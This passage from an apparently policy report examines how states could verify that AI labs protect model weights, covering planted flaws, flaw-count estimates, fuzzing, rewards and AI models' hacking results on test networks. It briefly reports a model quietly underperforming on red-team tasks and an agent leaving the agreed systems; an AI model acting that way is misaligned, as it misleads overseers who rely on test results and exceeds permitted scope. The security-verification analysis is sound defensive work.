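| Control of a supplier's software on one machine | A break-in at the supplier, perhaps years earlier | A tampered update doesn't lead to the weights |
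| Network plans and source code | A long spying operation | The defences don't depend on secrecy |

The host would rather not give a rival any of these things, and it can't make the team forget the plans afterwards. It might hand over an account that is useless for reaching the weights, so the verifier should pick one at random from a list that inspectors have checked. Access can also be too generous, because a team that starts as an administrator with permission to copy the weights will succeed at every lab, however secure. The test is most useful when the team starts with the most access that the host claims its lab can withstand.

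Even then, the test would still miss 18 of the 80 insecure labs, because an engineer's account doesn't help the team find out what an attacker could do by altering a chip at the factory. Still, if the verifier mainly fears other states, the four weeks that the model timetable allows for a test that starts with inside access look too short.

### Planting weaknesses

Software companies sometimes check their testers by adding errors to a program and counting how many the testers catch. A referee could check a red team the same way by having ten weaknesses planted, such as a password left in a shared folder or an account with too many permissions. If the team reports six of them, its power against flaws of that kind is about 60%.

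Ten is a small sample. Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, while 60 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 50% and 70%.

The 60% also applies only to single flaws, and a thief may need to exploit several in a row. A team that finds each flaw 60% of the time would complete a route that depends on three of them only about 22% of the time (0.6³). To measure the power of the whole test, the referee would need to plant complete routes. For example, the host could build 20 copies of the weight store, experts could leave one way into each, and the referee could count how many flags the team captures.

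Planting routes also helps when red teams hide their successes. In an earlier example, a team got into 90% of the insecure labs but reported only half of its successes. If the team couldn't tell planted routes from real ones and hid half of both, it would report about 45% of the planted routes. Outsiders who took 0.45 as the test's power would correctly raise their belief after a reported failure from 0.20 to 0.31, even without knowing about the hiding. The method fails if the team hides only the routes it would most like to keep.

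The host shouldn't choose the planted flaws, because it would benefit from easy ones. If a team finds nine out of ten and then fails to capture the flag, the lab looks very secure, even if the flaws were easy. The verifier shouldn't choose them either, since it could tell its team where to look. That leaves experts from a third country, who would have to plant the flaws in replicas or on closely watched machines, because a thief might find a flaw planted in a live lab before the test ends.

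The biggest limitation of planted flaws is that they tend to be easier to find than natural ones. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes an index of AI models' hacking abilities in which finding planted flaws in a small section of code is the "easy test" and finding new zero-days in a large section is the "difficult" one.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some idea of how large the gap between planted and unplanted flaws can be. OpenAI's model averaged 100% on narrow, well-defined challenges about finding and exploiting flaws. It solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, on current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. The two sets differ in other ways too, so planting doesn't explain the whole gap.

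The experts could instead reintroduce flaws that the lab has already fixed, which are at least mistakes that real engineers made. But somebody has already found these flaws, so they are probably easier to find than flaws nobody has found. The verifier should therefore treat the share of planted flaws its team finds as an optimistic estimate of the team's chance of finding the routes an OC5 attacker would use.

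### Estimating what two teams missed

A team that doesn't reach the flag usually still finds several flaws. If two teams attack the same lab without talking to each other, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many flaws both of them missed.

Say that the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it was equally likely to find any flaw in the lab, then its 10 flaws are also about a third of the total, which must be about 30. In general the estimate is

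first team's flaws × second team's flaws ÷ flaws in common

One team found 12 flaws and the other found 10, with 4 in common, which gives an estimated total of 30 (12 × 10 ÷ 4). Together they found 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging some, putting them back and checking what share of the next catch has tags.

| Flaws found by both teams | Estimated total | Different flaws found | Estimated flaws remaining |
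|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 8 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap, which depends partly on luck. It will also tend to be too low if both teams learned the same methods and run the same software, because they are likely to find the same flaws. If they found 8 flaws in common instead of 4, for example, the formula would give an estimate of only one remaining flaw, even though the lab would be no safer.

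Shared blind spots are worse because they can't be detected from the teams' results. If the lab has another 30 flaws in its supply chain and neither team looks there, the teams still find 12 and 10 flaws, with 4 in common. The estimate is still 30 although the true total is 60, and 42 flaws remain unfound instead of 12.

The states could reduce this bias by choosing teams with different training and tools, but they shouldn't divide the lab between the teams. If one team tests only the buildings and the other only the networks, their findings will barely overlap, and the estimate will be far too high.

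With AI agents, the verifier can use hundreds of runs instead of two teams. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives a formula for estimating the number of undiscovered flaws from such runs, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of flaws found in exactly one run and f₂ is the number found in exactly two. If 200 runs find 40 flaws, of which 10 appear in one run and 5 in two, the formula gives an estimate of 10²/(2×5), or about 10 more flaws. This estimate is also likely to be too low, because all 200 runs may share one model's blind spots.

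None of these estimates shows whether a thief could reach the weights, since many flaws would not help with that. But they do provide some evidence from a failed test. A host would find it awkward to call its lab secure if the same two teams' results suggested that 12 flaws remained.

### When a search finds nothing

If the testers find no flaws, there is no overlap to count. Böhme mainly asks how much assurance a search that finds nothing provides. The paper grew out of a meeting with a company whose testing software helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much testing was enough or how much risk could remain, and the company decided mostly from experience.

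The company's software was a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for misbehaviour. Böhme's proposal is to keep count of the different ways the tested program behaves. After n inputs, the probability that the next input produces a behaviour nobody has seen yet is about

f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If many behaviours have turned up only once, there are probably many more to come. An undiscovered flaw would count as a new behaviour, so the probability that the next input exposes one should be no higher than this.

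Suppose a fuzzer tests the device that limits how fast data can leave a weight store. It tries 10 million inputs, finds no flaw and triggers 20 behaviours exactly once each. The chance that the next input reveals a flaw is then at most about one in 500,000. But an attacker can also try 10 million inputs, and might trigger as many as 20 new behaviours. The states would therefore need to agree on the acceptable risk for a whole attack, not for one input.

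The estimate covers only attackers who have about the same resources as the testers, or fewer, and a fuzzer no better than theirs. An OC5 attacker has far more resources and probably better tools. The estimate also covers only flaws that the fuzzer can trigger and recognise. Böhme's example is a phone app that goes wrong when the battery runs low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery won't find that flaw however long it runs.

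The simple formula also assumes that each input is independent of earlier ones. A red team learns from every step, so its attack on a whole lab doesn't fit the formula well. Fuzzing is better suited to the security equipment, because the verifier could test its own copy of a device for longer than most thieves could.

### Paying strangers to break in

A host could also offer money to anyone who captures a flag. If it raises the reward by $500,000 every six months and somebody collects it at $3 million, a break-in probably costs less than $3 million. If nobody collects it at that price, a break-in may cost more. An open reward therefore tests the cost part of the imaginary lab's claim about attackers with $2 million, without relying on one team's skill.

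The recent costs of developing attacks suggest that a failed test with a small reward would prove very little. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to turn a known Linux flaw into an attack that gives full control of the machine, in less than a day and for under $2,000 in computing costs. Finding a new flaw worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars. A $1 million reward would pay for about 500 attempts at $2,000 each, so a team of attackers might reasonably risk the money.

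An unclaimed reward is still hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody with the right skills tried, so the host should publish how many people took part and how long they spent. Or somebody may have found a way in and kept it secret. Ablon and Bogart found that most of a zero-day's price comes from its scarcity and its value to buyers, not from the labour of developing it. A $3 million reward wouldn't persuade someone to disclose a route that a thief could use to steal a model that cost $100 million to train. An intelligence service would be even less likely to claim the reward.

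Inviting strangers to attack a live lab would be reckless and would raise all the legal problems of a normal test. Rewards for successful attacks therefore work best for replicas and equipment. These attacks show what outsiders can do from a distance, but not what a disloyal employee could do.

### Whether attackers find the same flaws

A red team's failure is more informative about other attackers if they would look for weaknesses in the same places. Suppose a red team and a thief can each get into 30 of 100 labs. If their successes are independent, the thief can get into 21 of the 70 labs where the red team fails. That is 30%, the same as across all 100 labs, so the failed test provides no information about the thief. If 24 of the labs are vulnerable to both, the thief can get into only 6 of those 70, or about 9%.

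The best evidence from before AI suggests that people searching for zero-days rarely find the same ones. Ablon and Bogart studied exploits developed between 2002 and 2016 by a private group that they treated as similar to a state's hackers. Other people found and published only about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stockpile in a typical year, and 40% over 14 years. A flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. One likely reason for the low overlap is that searchers use different methods, and fuzzing often finds different flaws than reading code does.

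At that rate, two states might each hold ten zero-days that work against the same lab and have none in common. If the verifier used all ten of its own and the lab patched them, the rival would probably still have nine or ten.

That is a loose inference. The study measured how often secret flaws became public, not how much two secret stockpiles overlap, as Clary (2017) noted in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Two intelligence services may want access to different targets, so their stockpiles may overlap even less. A conference presentation by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, compared RAND's figure with a Harvard estimate of 10% to 15%. Harvard's researchers counted duplicate discoveries in four products and found that the rate varied from 2.4% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, to 21.9% for Android.

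AI tools seem to be increasing the overlap. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period, the short time between a private report and the public fix. Three weeks later, Bagnall (2026) replied in the same discussion that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, received more than one report.

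These are two maintainers' impressions, and public bug reports aren't comparable with a secret stockpile. But the mechanism is plausible, because people who ask similar models similar questions are likely to get similar answers.

If it is right, a failed test that used a leading public model is better evidence than it used to be about thieves who rely on public models. The same overlap makes repeated tests with such models less valuable, and it makes two-team estimates too low if both teams use the same AI tools.

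For OC5 attackers the effect could go the other way. Once many people can find a flaw, somebody will probably report it and the manufacturer will fix it. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of autumn 2026, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The zero-days left in a top state's stockpile will increasingly be the ones that public tools can't find. A red team that relies on those tools would then be a worse guide to what such a state can do, even though it finds more flaws overall.

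### What AI attackers can do

AI attackers improved quickly during 2026. One of AISI's test networks, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from studying the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

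The first simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The model failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial site, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

A newer version of Mythos then completed all the simulations AISI had at the time (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*), so AISI built harder ones. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest so far, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

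*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which the models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to recover the scrambled password of the top administrator in the company's research division. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models ran their own experiments on the defences and built tools as they went, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

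An AI lab should be harder to steal from than this network. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to the alarms. AISI had switched off one of Windows' stronger defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better start than AISI intended.

Even so, the result shows how misleading a failed test can be. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, so a verifier that had only that model would have seen only failed tests on a network that newer models take over every time.

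Real products are harder to attack. In Irregular's tests on current software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of those in the top category, "Elite". It found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database that let it run commands on the server. It did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

Irregular also tested how well the model avoids detection, which had hardly changed since GPT-5.6 Sol (52%, up from 51%). Copying the weights takes time, so a lab with alert defenders may be safer from these agents than their success at breaking in suggests, and a test without defenders wouldn't show this.

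### Cheap tests and better-armed states

AI attacks are cheap enough to make a different testing schedule possible. At $168 a run, the $2 million in the imaginary lab's claim would buy nearly 12,000 runs. Runs with weaker models cost even less. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that a long run on AISI's simulations costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On those simulations, models that anyone can download were about seven months behind the best closed ones.

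Frequent tests catch flaws that come and go. If a careless change opens a way in on a random day and someone closes it 30 days later, a 12-week attack run once a year has only about a 31% chance of overlapping with it. Weekly tests would have about four chances to find it.

Public models also make it easier to trust a failed test. A referee can run the model, so outsiders don't have to take the verifier's word for how hard the attackers tried. Anyone can first try the same model on a test network to see how good it is. A third country without strong hackers of its own could run such tests too. However, a model may perform below its ability without giving any sign of it, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*.

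Somebody still has to check what the agents report. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, but by late May 2026 outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them. They confirmed about 91% of those, although the sample was probably not random. Only one of the eight published flaws that the model rated critical kept that rating after review. A captured flag avoids most of this work, because the referee only has to check the file.

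Running agents every week also multiplies the chances that one leaves the agreed systems, as AISI's did in July.

The main argument against relying on cheap tests is that the most dangerous attackers have better tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected in 2025 that only "highly capable state actors" would have the resources to build their own AI models for hacking, and that other groups would use existing ones, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The most advanced AI operations are also expected to stay mostly with such states, according to *Five eyes on AIs*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya of a more recent warning from the Five Eyes alliance. These states can also combine AI with spies, zero-days and tampered hardware.

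The argument is convincing for OC5 but much less convincing for weaker attackers. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* also predicts that AI hacking tools will spread to more states and criminal groups. Those attackers will mostly use the same models as the referee, so frequent failed tests would be decent evidence that the lab can keep them out, at least until the next generation of models arrives. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and later models outpaced even that. Ability that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold in a year, so the referee should repeat the tests whenever a much stronger model appears.

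For OC5, the verifying state would have to bring its own best AI model and start it inside the lab. The state may well refuse, because a host that records the attack could learn how the model works, or even copy it if the model runs on the host's machines. The verifier would then be asking the host to trust it with access to the weights while refusing to trust the host with its own model.
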